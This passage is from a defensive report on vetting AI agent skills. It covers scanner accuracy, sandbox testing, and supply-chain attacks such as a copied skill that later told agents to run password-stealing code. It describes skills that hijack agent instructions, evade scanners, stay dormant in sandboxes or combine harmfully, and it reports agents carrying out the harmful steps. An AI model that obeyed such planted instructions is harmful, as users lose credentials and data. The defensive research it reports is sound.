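A good score may mean little on unfamiliar skills. In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues also tried skill-vetter on SkillSafetyBench, a collection they had not used before. With Qwen3.6 and its original prompt, skill-vetter had missed 7.0% of malicious skills in the main test, but here it missed about 109 of 154, or 71%. With the new guidance, it missed about 114.

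Guo and colleagues found a similar reversal inside MalSkillBench, their collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Most of the malicious skills are artificial, designed to cover many kinds of attack. Most of the 703 real ones use fake prerequisites and come from a few campaigns. This table compares recall on the whole collection with recall on the real malicious skills alone.

| Scanner | Recall, all malicious skills | Recall, real skills only | Benign skills flagged |
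| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco's scanner with a model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk's scanner | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal appears to be one of the worst scanners in the first column and one of the best in the second. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that deliver malware, which make up most of the real attacks, but only 9.1% of those that steal credentials directly. Its 87.9% detection rate is therefore a good estimate of how well it would handle another attack like ClawHavoc, but a poor guide to how it would handle other kinds. Its very low false positive rate may also be partly due to the choice of test samples, because Guo and colleagues used benign skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening.

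A scanner from Sentry, a company that makes software-monitoring tools, had the highest recall on the whole collection, 98.4%, but it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign skills. Most other scanners were much weaker at catching attacks in a skill's written instructions than in its code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of those in instructions, and it caught only 35.8% of skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers.

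Older security tools did not reliably separate malicious skills from benign ones. Guo and colleagues tried 11 tools built to check software packages or detect prompt injection. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 benign ones. Datadog's GuardDog flagged 49 benign skills but caught only 15.4% of the malicious ones. One prompt-injection detector flagged every skill in the collection.

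Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Malicious SkillBench* why a scanner can do well on one collection and badly on the next. They merged public datasets into 9,740 skills and trained simple programs to recognise malicious ones from the words they contain. When they mixed all the sources and tested on a random fifth, the best program flagged 9.4% of benign skills. When they tested it on three sources left out of training, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of benign ones. It had apparently learned to flag unfamiliar writing styles. Anyone who trains and tests a scanner on one dataset could easily mistake this for an ability to detect attacks.

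How researchers set up a scanner can matter even more than the dataset. Four teams tested Cisco's scanner without a language model, and their recall results range from 2.5% to 91%.

| Test | Set-up of Cisco's scanner | Recall | Benign skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | No model; main instruction text only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | No model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
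| Yang and colleagues | No model; high or critical findings count | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No model; any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With Qwen3 8B, a small model | 85% | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | With Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |

The lowest figure comes from a test in which the scanner received only each skill's main text, without its scripts. SkillSpector, tested the same way and without its model, caught nothing, but its rules caught 52.0% when Yang and colleagues ran them on complete skills. These results are weak evidence of how either product performs in normal use.

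The 91% comes from Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), who tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They first used a different set of skills to find the number of alerts that best separated malicious from benign, which was one for Cisco's scanner. Any alert, even a minor one, therefore counted as a flag, and this caught nearly all the malicious skills but also flagged more than half of the benign ones. Two-thirds of the benign skills came from a public list that nobody had checked for this purpose, so a few of the apparent false alarms may be correct.

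Adding a language model did not improve the results in that test, perhaps because the model was small. A much larger one, Qwen3.5 122B, did not do well either when it received only the skill's contents. It caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of the 60 benign ones. When the researchers also gave it the findings of fixed rules, it became more cautious about flagging skills but not more accurate, flagging only 3 benign skills and catching just 28 malicious ones.

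A published score is therefore useful to a marketplace or company only if the test used the same version, model and threshold as its own setup, and skills like the ones it expects to scan. Yang and colleagues' ranking is the best general guide because their test covers the most collections under the same conditions, but it does not show that skill-vetter would perform best everywhere.

### What an alarm is worth when malicious skills are rare

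Malicious skills are rare, which inflates scanners' counts and also makes any single alarm less likely to be correct. In Yang and colleagues' test, 95.7% of the skills that skill-vetter flagged with Qwen3.6 were malicious, but 60% of all the skills in the test were malicious. On a marketplace, the proportion of malicious skills is probably below 1%.

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 0.16% are malicious, the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. That makes 16 malicious skills and 9,984 harmless ones. A scanner with skill-vetter's accuracy would catch 93.0% of the malicious skills, or about 15, and wrongly flag 6.3% of the harmless ones, or about 629. Only about 15 of its 644 alarms, or 1 in 43, would be correct.

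If 1.9% of the 10,000 skills are malicious, as in Snyk's sample of February 2026, there are 190 malicious skills. The scanner catches about 177 of them and also flags about 618 harmless skills, so only about 22% of the flagged skills are malicious. The middle row of this table uses a malicious share of 0.3%, the best single estimate for broad collections.

| Share malicious | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that are right | Passed skills that are malicious |
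| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16% | 15 of 16 | 1 | 629 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 8,400 |
| 0.3% | 28 of 30 | 2 | 628 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 1.9% | 177 of 190 | 13 | 618 | 1 in 4.5 | 1 in 690 |

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, where p is the share of skills that are malicious, is:

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

Cisco's scanner, the best of those that marketplaces use, does worse because it flags more harmless skills. With Qwen3.6, about 1 in 118 of its alarms would be correct if 0.16% of skills were malicious, and about 1 in 11 if 1.9% were. Its slightly higher recall hardly affects the result, because when malicious skills are this rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching the last few attacks does.

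These calculations assume that the scanner is as accurate on a marketplace as in the test, which there are good reasons to doubt. Many marketplace skills are risky without being malicious. The test mostly left these out, and scanners probably flag them more often than other harmless skills. SkillSpector's results on ClawHub also suggest that accuracy is lower on a marketplace. Reviewers in an earlier study confirmed about 0.6% of ClawHub's skills as malicious. Even if SkillSpector caught all of them, only about 1 in 75 of its "do not install" recommendations would be for a malicious skill.

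Recall may be lower too. If attackers switched to skills like those in SkillSafetyBench, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would miss about 11 of the 16 malicious skills instead of 1. The 0.16% and 1.9% shares are also uncertain.

The calculation also treats every skill as equally suspect before the scan. A user who has found an unknown program in a skill's prerequisites already has reason to suspect it, so a flag on that skill is much more likely to be right. A flag from a scanner with skill-vetter's accuracy multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by about 15, and a pass divides them by about 13, so the odds after the scan depend on the odds before it.

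By contrast, VirusTotal almost never flags a benign skill in Guo and colleagues' full collection, but it misses most attacks. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by more than 200, while a pass reduces them by only about a fifth. ClawHub's own engine is similar. A clean result from either is weak evidence of safety unless the main worry is known malware.

### What a pass justifies and what a flag justifies

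A pass means that a particular scanner, with particular settings, did not find enough in one version of a skill to block it. If the scanner has a good record, the skill is also less likely to be malicious than an average unscanned one. Cisco warns in its documentation that a scan with no findings does not mean there is no risk, and OpenClaw tells users in its announcement that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe.

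A skill can pass an audit even if the report lists risks. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *tencent-docs* (2026), an audit displayed on skills.sh, rates a skill for working with Tencent's online documents as "SAFE". It also notes that the skill installs a package system-wide and brings web pages into the agent's context without marking them as untrusted, so a malicious page might be able to give the agent instructions. The rating may be reasonable, since neither behaviour shows bad intent. But a company that forbids system-wide installations would have to read the findings as well as the rating to discover that the skill breaks its rules.

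A pass also covers only what the scanner could read. NVIDIA warns that SkillSpector may miss attacks in languages other than English and can't analyse compiled or encrypted code, or text in images. Nor can a scan of the package check a program that the skill downloads later. Yang and colleagues cite research in which attackers divide a harmful task among several skills, each of which passes on its own. And because many scanners are open source, a malicious publisher can test a skill against them before publishing and keep rewriting it until it passes.

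A flag is a reason to find out what the scanner found and whether the skill's purpose explains it, but it isn't enough to call the publisher an attacker. In *aig-scanner* (2026), another audit on skills.sh, the security company Socket gives a warning about Tencent's own scanning skill. The skill can probe private networks, and it sends the user's model keys and agent settings to a scanning server, but Socket calls it "a legitimate but high-risk security tool rather than malware".

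The warning helps someone decide whether to install that skill because it identifies the server as the thing to check. A user who runs the server on a private machine may have little to fear, but one who connects to a stranger's server would be giving that stranger their keys. If the scan instead flags known malware, such as through a hash match, the user should not install the skill, and should treat the machine as compromised if the program has already run.

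## Running a skill to see what it does

A scanner predicts a skill's behaviour from its files. A reviewer can also install the skill in a sandbox, give an agent a task that calls for it, and record what happens. Monitoring software logs the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. For the malicious CSV skill, the log would show the sales table being sent to an outside address, regardless of whether the instruction was in SKILL.md or a script. The log can also show what a program downloaded by the skill does, which a scan of the package can't.

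A log records only what a skill does during a particular run. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub and ran all but three of them. About half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but the logs recorded shell use for only about one in twelve.

Reading skills and running them also flagged mostly different ones. Of the 336 skills that either method flagged as a threat, 292 were flagged only by reading, 33 only by running, and 11 by both. The flags are mostly unreviewed verdicts from a scanner that some of the researchers' own company built, so they don't show which method was right more often, but they do suggest that neither can replace the other.

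### From 98,380 skills to 157

Running skills takes time, so researchers usually read them first and run only those that look suspicious. In a study that appeared in February 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues started with 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and used GPT-5.2 to find manipulative instructions that fixed rules would miss. This left 4,287 candidates.

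The researchers ran every candidate in an isolated container with a 60-second limit. They planted decoy credentials, fake keys with no legitimate use, so an attempt to send one out is a strong sign of theft. They started each skill in the ways its documentation described and with inputs GPT-5.2 had written, and repeated the run three to five times with different inputs. They looked for four indicators: a decoy leaving the container, contact with an undocumented address, scrambled code that unpacked into hidden functions, and an unexpected attempt to gain administrator rights. They found at least one of these in 762 skills.

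Two researchers then independently reviewed all 762 skills, comparing the logs and code with the documentation. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious, which left 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as credential managers and penetration-testing programs. Suspicious behaviour in a test run was therefore a false alarm about four times out of five.

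The researchers report that 99.6% of the skills their method flags as malicious are malicious. However, the malicious skills in that test came from the 157 that the method had already confirmed. Yang and colleagues later reviewed those 157 and upheld 95, which is a more independent check.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found two main types of attack. The 110 "Data Thieves" download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials, and don't try to override the agent's instructions. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" override those instructions without downloading code. Eight skills do both, and the remaining 23 do neither. Test runs are probably better at exposing Data Thieves than Agent Hijackers, because downloads and connections appear in a log. But the email skill that secretly copied messages to an attacker would have had nothing to send in a container without an email account.

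One actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), each imitating a different brand. All 85 share 26 identical lines, including a promise that credentials are "never transmitted", and install a program from the attacker's server. At least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves came from this actor, so the split between the two types may not be typical of attackers in general. The marketplaces eventually removed all 157 skills.

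Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, similarly narrowed down a ClawHub snapshot from April. They analysed the files of its 66,157 skills, selected 2,473 to run, and confirmed 627 as malicious. The runs were only supporting evidence, and human reviewers made the final decision.

### Running the task again without the skill

A log shows what the agent did but not whether the skill caused it. For some skills, Pandey and colleagues also ran a control in which the agent worked without the skill. In every control run, the agent used a shell and read environment settings, where programs often keep their keys, so neither action was evidence about the skills. Most skills in the study had no control run.

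SkillSentry, which Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, introduced in August, makes this comparison for every test. A model first reads the skill's description and lists what the advertised task requires. It then looks in the package for behaviour that might go further, and designs a test for each suspicion. If a script in the CSV skill seemed to search for keys, SkillSentry would create a fake key file for it to find. The agent would then do the same task four times from matching starting points:

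| | Without the skill | With the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary files | Summarises the table | Summarises the table and uploads it |
| Ordinary files and a fake key | Summarises the table | Summarises the table, then uploads it and the key |

SkillSentry discards everything that also happens without the skill, which leaves the two uploads. An action counts as a violation only if the agent completed it, something in the package explains it, and the advertised task doesn't need it. If the agent never reaches the suspected behaviour, the verdict is "unresolved" instead of a pass.

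Li and colleagues describe a skill called oura-briefing, whose documentation says it deletes temporary files only after the user confirms. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared when the skill was on and stayed when it was off. An agent using skill-vetter, the auditing procedure that did best in Yang and colleagues' test, had relied on the documentation and passed the skill. The run proves that the skill deletes files without confirmation, but the cause could be a careless developer who forgot the confirmation step. Li and colleagues call the skill malicious, but under Yang and colleagues' definitions it might be only risky.

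This table compares SkillSentry with skill-vetter running in OpenClaw. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful skills caught, and the second is the share of harmless skills flagged.

| Collection | SkillSentry | skill-vetter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmfulSkillBench (harmful skills only) | 99.5% / – | 89.0% / – |
| SkillTrustBench | 96.1% / 4.2% | 97.5% / 49.5% |
| MalSkillBench | 94.7% / 2.3% | 98.7% / 3.9% |
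| POISE (attacks rewritten to evade scanners) | 98.4% / 6.7% | 2.8% / 14.3% |

SkillSentry's advantage is greatest when attackers have disguised the harmful part, because rewording an instruction doesn't change what happens when the agent follows it. On MalSkillBench, however, skill-vetter caught more attacks than SkillSentry, even though that collection should favour test runs. When Guo and colleagues generated its 3,214 artificial attacks, they kept only those whose harmful behaviour occurred in a monitored sandbox, so attacks that do no harm in a sandbox are probably underrepresented.

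Most of SkillSentry's success depends on reading the skill first. When Li and colleagues ran skills without using the files to design the tests, they caught only 8% of the harmful skills in SkillTrustBench and 4% in MalSkillBench. Reading alone caught 80% and 84%. Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 skills of each kind. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 8% and 80% is too large to be due to chance.

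Truong-Le and colleagues also found that sandbox logs improve detection. Given only a skill's contents, their model caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of 60 benign ones. When it also had the logs, it caught 63 and flagged only 5. Adding the findings of fixed rules raised the number caught to 68 without more false alarms. However, part of the improvement from the logs may come from better reading of the skills rather than from running them, because the sandbox agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which read each skill, skipped dangerous steps and noted what it had skipped.

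### Harm during a successful task

A skill can do its advertised job and still cause harm along the way, so checking the agent's output is not enough. In May 2026, *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues) tested this with 91 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones. In every task, the user asks for something ordinary, such as editing slides or drafting an email. In the malicious tasks, the installed skill adds a harmful step, such as adding an extra recipient or running a script that reads secrets while it processes a spreadsheet. Ten of the malicious tasks use real skills from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by altering popular skills.

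The researchers decided in advance what evidence would show that an attack had succeeded for each malicious task. Agents often completed the user's request and the harmful step together. Attacks that changed settings or connected services succeeded especially often because they resembled normal setup work.

The results also depended on the model and the software around it. In this table, "basic tools" means the model had only a minimal set of tools, and "no attack seen" covers both attacks that never started and runs that left no evidence of an attack.

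| Model and surrounding software | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | No attack seen | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6, basic tools | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, basic tools | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku, basic tools | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic tools | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
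| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who vetted these 91 skills with GPT-5.4-mini and basic tools would have seen nothing wrong with 48 of them. The same model would have carried out more of the attacks in Codex. A clean result with one agent is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe with another.

For vetting, a blocked attack is as useful as a successful one, because the refusal reveals the harmful step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code exposed 89 of the 91 attacks by carrying them out or blocking them. With basic tools, the same model exposed only 47. A cautious agent can be a good test agent, as long as it gets far enough into the skill to reach the harmful part.

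### Testing a whole agent against its description

A company may want to vet a complete agent whose files it can't read. Such agents often come with an agent card, which lists what the agent can do. Other agents use this card to decide whether to give it work. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (August 2026) introduces AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent's behavior matches its card.

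Red Hat's example is an agent that claims to look up current weather. AgentTrust sends it requests within its declared abilities (the weather in Paris), requests clearly outside them (scheduling a meeting), and near misses. Near misses produced the most violations. One example is asking how much snow Boston had last winter, since the agent offers current conditions and not historical totals.

A model rates each answer for compliance. If the agent's internal records are available, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. A single use of a tool that the agent's card doesn't cover reduces its entire trust score to zero, even if its answer scores well. This could happen if an agent used such a tool and then politely refused to schedule a meeting. The records can also show that an agent answered a weather question from memory instead of looking it up.

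Red Hat acknowledges that AgentTrust tests only single exchanges, that the judging model may share the agent's weaknesses, and that agents with dozens of tools are hard to cover. The article gives no accuracy figures. AgentTrust also checks a narrower property than safety. If the declared weather tool secretly copied each request to a stranger, the tool records might still look normal.

### Why a harmful skill may look clean

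Harmful code may run only when triggered, for example by a certain date, an administrator account or a computer name that suggests a real company. Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of their 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and concluded that 93.2% contained triggers that their 60-second runs had not set off. They call these skills dormant malware. If the same share of all 4,130 were malware, about 3.9% of the original collection would be malicious, 13 times the best estimate of 0.3%. Many of the triggers may therefore be ordinary conditions in harmless code, but the sample still shows that a short run can leave a lot of code untested.

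A longer run would help with delayed attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues allowed 300 seconds, but their full system still missed 12 of 80 malicious skills. But some attacks need more than one session. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 1.9% of the 413 candidates contained attacks that store something in one session and use it in a later one. An attacker can also write code that checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing if it finds them.

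A test can miss what a skill does because the agent never uses the relevant part. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration. The agent never ran the script in their tests because no file in those skills mentions it, but a user might run it by hand. The agent may also ignore the skill altogether. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), researchers gave agents 83 skills for checking blockchain programs. In the same version of Codex, GPT-5.5 loaded skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never loaded any. A test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have produced 40 clean runs even if the skills were harmful.

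The time and tokens needed to run skills are a problem mainly for marketplaces. Liu, Chen and colleagues processed their whole collection in about 72 hours on one server, but they ran only 4.4% of it. On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens per skill, roughly 60 times as many tokens as skill-vetter. At that rate, testing the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub one after another would take 118 days and about 16 billion input tokens. A marketplace could finish sooner by running many tests at once, but it would use just as many tokens. Two minutes is a short wait for someone who wants to install a single skill.

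### What a clean run proves

A clean run shows only that the monitoring recorded no harm while one agent did certain tasks with one version of the skill in one environment. Repeating the run helps if the harm occurs at random. A malicious skill that acts in one run out of 20 has a 60% chance of getting through ten runs unnoticed (0.95¹⁰), and a reviewer would need 59 runs to bring that below 5%. If the skill acts only when it finds a file that the sandbox doesn't contain, repeating the same run won't reveal the harm.

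The value of a pass also depends heavily on the test. Suppose 0.3% of skills, or about 1 in 330, are malicious. If a single run misses 48 of every 91 malicious skills, as GPT-5.4-mini with basic tools did, and never raises a false alarm, a pass lowers the chance that a skill is malicious only to about 1 in 630. With SkillSentry's error rates on SkillTrustBench, a pass lowers it to about 1 in 8,200. Both figures assume that the attacks on a marketplace resemble those in the tests, but Zhuang and colleagues chose their attacks to cover many kinds of harm, not to match how common each kind is.

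Before relying on a clean run, a reviewer should check the log to confirm that the agent loaded the skill and ran its scripts. The test should use the same model and surrounding software as the planned installation, and include decoys of anything the skill might steal. The reviewer still has to read any suspicious part of the skill that the agent never reached.

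## A verdict covers one version at one time

Reviewers scan or run a skill as it exists on a particular day. Afterwards, its publisher may release a new version, the web pages and packages it relies on may change, and the agent may use it together with skills that the reviewers never saw. Any of these changes can make the verdict wrong, even if the reviewers made no mistake.

### Skills that change after review

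Most changes to skills are honest maintenance. In *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues followed 84,200 skills on GitHub through 750,898 commits, or saved sets of changes. In 83.1% of cases, the next change came within a week. That figure describes actively maintained skills, because Huang and colleagues excluded any with three commits or fewer. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most software engineering skills on ClawHub stopped changing after their first release.

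Even a one-line update can change what an agent does. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and found that 55% of the revisions changed a rule or procedure. The study then tested rules that publishers had added, using requests where each rule applied. One update to a note-taking skill added a one-line instruction to read an index file. None of 80 answers from 16 models referred to that file with the old version, while 43 did with the new one. On average, adding a rule raised compliance by 41 percentage points when the model had the skill's full text in its context window.

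The publishers meant these rules to help, but a harmful line in an update would reach the agent in the same way. More than a third of the revisions carried the signature of an AI agent or bot, so the publisher may not have read every new line either. Yet *Agent Skill Security* (2026) notes that a new version starts out "inheriting trust accumulated by prior versions".

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker exploited this trust on skills.sh in July 2026. On July 2, the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The directory recorded the first installations on July 5, when the skill files were still exact copies of the genuine ones. On July 11, the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and keys. The listings kept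 their names and installation counts. The installation counters for this family of skills had passed 1.7 million by August 2.

A reviewer who checked the skill files on July 8 would have correctly found nothing wrong with them. But the attacker had put malicious code elsewhere in the repository on July 6, an early sign that a review of only the skill's folder would have missed. The later setup guide led agents to install that code too.

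The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Security researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned harmful. Zenity Labs found the skills while running a large batch in a sandbox. Zenity (2026) announced a new skill-analysis service along with the research, so the company has a commercial interest in such findings. Still, the installation counts come from skills.sh, and Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

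A stranger can also take over a skill without its author's knowledge. If a GitHub user renames an account, someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository at the old address. A directory that only links to that address would then send users the new owner's files. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could take over this way. They supplied 121 listed skills, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on Skills Directory.

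Holzbauer and colleagues demonstrated a risk rather than an attack, and they kept the account names reserved so that nobody could exploit them. Most of the skills had few users. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories with enough downloads, which protects the most popular ones. But the researchers checked only repositories with at least five stars, so there may be more than seven vulnerable repositories. ClawHub avoids the problem by distributing its own copies, and the researchers recommended that the other two marketplaces do the same.

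### Pinning, rescanning and reviewing updates

Pinning means fixing an installed extension to one exact version, identified by a hash or a commit. Someone who installed and pinned the copied Paperclip skills on July 8 would have kept the harmless files after July 11, but someone who did so on July 12 would have kept the harmful ones. Pinning therefore helps only if the reviewer approved the pinned version.

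The installed files can also change without an update. Zenity describes a skill that secretly replaces the tool Claude uses to create skills. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent should not be able to alter a skill during a session without a person's approval. The system would log the skill's hash before and after any approved change, and someone would have to verify the new version before the next session. A user can get part of this protection by regularly comparing the hashes of installed skills with those of the approved versions.

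A serious drawback of pinning is that the skill also stops receiving security fixes. If a developer removes a line that prints a password, anyone who stays on the old version remains exposed. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that such fixes are uncommon and that many achieve little. They ran two scanners before and after 876 changes that developers had made for security reasons. With Cisco's scanner, serious findings decreased after 15.2% of the changes and increased after 12.5%. The corresponding figures for Snyk's scanner were 10.8% and 7.3%. Scanners are a rough measure of this, since a real fix may address a problem they never flagged. Even if useful fixes are rare, someone whose pinned skill has a serious flaw still needs one.

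Users who pin a skill to one version also miss ordinary improvements. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had people judge the work of three agents without knowing which version of a skill each agent had used. On tasks that called for the newer version's new rule, people judged the work correct about 10 percentage points more often when the agent had used that version.

The sensible compromise is to pin every skill and review updates promptly, starting with those the publisher describes as security fixes. The reviewer can compare the two versions and read only what changed, which for the altered PowerPoint skill would have been the three added lines. An attacker can call any update a security fix, so the reviewer still has to read the whole change.

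Some users might wait a few days before accepting any update, hoping others will discover malware first. A short wait would have been enough for the two PyPI packages but not for the skills, because nobody reported those for three weeks.

Marketplaces can also rescan their whole catalogues every day. This catches changed files, and it can catch unchanged ones if the scanner's rules or malware database have improved. At the prices in Yang and colleagues' test, scanning all of ClawHub daily would cost about $31,000 a year with Qwen3.6 and about $16 million with GPT-5.4. Model-based verdicts are unstable, so daily scans would also raise some alarms when a skill hasn't changed.

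A daily scan may also come too late. On the day the Paperclip copies turned harmful, the directory's 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installations for six of them. Removing a listing doesn't remove the copies that people have already installed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the skill format has no way to revoke them. TechRadar reported that after the July campaign, users had to delete the skills themselves. A company can do this quickly only if it keeps a list of the skills and versions its agents have installed.

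### Material outside the package

Pinning keeps the files in a skill's folder from changing, but some skills contain links to web pages with instructions for the agent to follow. A page can change while the skill's hash stays the same, because the address in the file hasn't changed.

In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated the limits of a one-time review with a skill it had built for designing landing pages. The skill relied on material outside its package, and agents later read something different from what reviewers had checked. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on company accounts. The skill collected only the user's email address.

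Li, Wu and colleagues write that AIR gained control of these agents, but The Hacker News notes that the number and the claim of full control both come only from AIR. The company has a reason to emphasise the danger, since it sells a platform for vetting agent add-ons, which SiliconANGLE says more than 20 companies use. Still, the weakness exists whether or not AIR's numbers are right. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* notes that Anthropic's own documentation warns about skills that fetch outside pages, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

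AIR also surveyed 142,836 published skills. Li, Wu and colleagues report that 17,822 of them (12.5%), with 6.7 million installations, drew on outside instructions that nobody had a good reason to trust. The count covers skills that someone could misuse, whether or not they are malicious. Many of the links probably lead to ordinary documentation.

Unpinned dependencies create the same gap. In January 2026, the security company SafeDep demonstrated an attack in which the package a script requests is harmless, or doesn't exist yet, at the time of the review. The attacker then publishes a malicious version, and the script installs it the next time it runs. Li, Wu and colleagues observe that no review could detect this attack, because there is nothing malicious to find yet. The remedy is a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the script uses. Adding one takes the author almost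 no effort, but it delays security fixes, just as pinning the skill does.

For web pages, the equivalent remedy is to reject any skill that tells the agent to follow directions from a website. The company can ask the author to copy the necessary documentation into the skill's folder, where scans and hashes cover it. If AIR's survey is right, a strict ban would exclude about one skill in eight. The copied documentation would also go out of date when the service it describes changes.

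A ban can't cover everything an agent reads. A research skill has to open web pages to be useful, and any page could contain a prompt injection. Rechecking the pages periodically helps only a little, since each check shows only what a page contained at that moment. Users of such skills have to rely mainly on limiting what the agent can do after it reads something hostile.

### Harmless skills that cause harm together

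Two skills can each pass vetting and still cause harm when an agent uses both. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one skill that loads a project's settings, including its passwords and API keys, so that programs can use them, and another that sends whatever data it receives to an outside address. Both are ordinary tools, but an agent that passes the output of the first to the second leaks the keys.

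In October, Zhou and colleagues reported how often this happens. They collected 4,000 public skills and chose 560 pairs whose combined abilities could cause one of eight kinds of harm, such as stealing credentials or installing a backdoor. Three scanners each passed about 98% of the skills when checking them individually. The researchers then gave an agent both skills in a pair and an ordinary task, and checked the sandbox for the harmful result. For comparison, they tested pairs with a related topic and pairs chosen at random. In another test, they rewrote both skills to be more harmful together while keeping each one acceptable to a scanner.

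| How the researchers chose the pairs | Harm with the original skills | Harm after rewriting both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abilities that complete each other | 17.0% | 52.3% |
| Related topic | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| At random | 3.1% | 4.5% |

The 17.0% applies to pairs selected for their potential to do harm. To use such a pair, an attacker would have to get both skills onto the same agent. The 3.1% for random pairs is a better guide to accidents, but it represents only about 17 of 560 pairs.

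*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common risky pairs of skills are without running them. The researchers listed ten dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. Among 1,520 ClawHub skills, 651 had none of these combinations on their own. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and an automatic check flagged 22.25% of them. From a human review of a sample of the flags, the researchers estimated that about 4% of all pairs were truly risky. A user with 20 such skills has 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), so about eight would be risky if the skills were a random selection.

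A risky pair of skills doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because the outcome also depends on how the model responds. Wang, Qian and colleagues asked three Claude models to download and run a file, with selected pairs installed. Haiku 4.5 started to do so in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 downloaded the file but didn't run it, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials. A risky pair may add little to what an agent can do if it can already read files and use the internet.

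One skill can also influence how an agent judges another. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built scenarios in which a security-checking skill reported favourably on something dangerous. On four of the five models they tested, the agent then went ahead in more than 96.5% of trials. In other scenarios, audit notes from one skill raised the share of risky requests the agent approved from 15.7% to 27.0%, although the notes gave no permission. An agent used to vet skills may therefore treat a report of "no problems found" as approval to install.

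The remedy is to vet the full set of installed skills. Wang, Qian and colleagues built a checker that takes less than a millisecond to compare a new skill with those already installed. It recognises only their ten combinations, and most of its warnings are false alarms. For the user with 20 skills, it would flag about 42 pairs, including the eight risky ones.

Reviewers can also run the whole set in a sandbox with decoy passwords and files, but they can't test every combination thoroughly. Testing every pair among 20 skills would take more than six hours at two minutes per pair, and there are 1,140 possible groups of three. It makes sense to start with pairs in which one skill handles secrets and the other sends data out, and to uninstall any skill that nobody uses. Every new skill or update changes the set, so reviewers have to retest the combinations it affects.

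## Publisher identity, provenance and reputation

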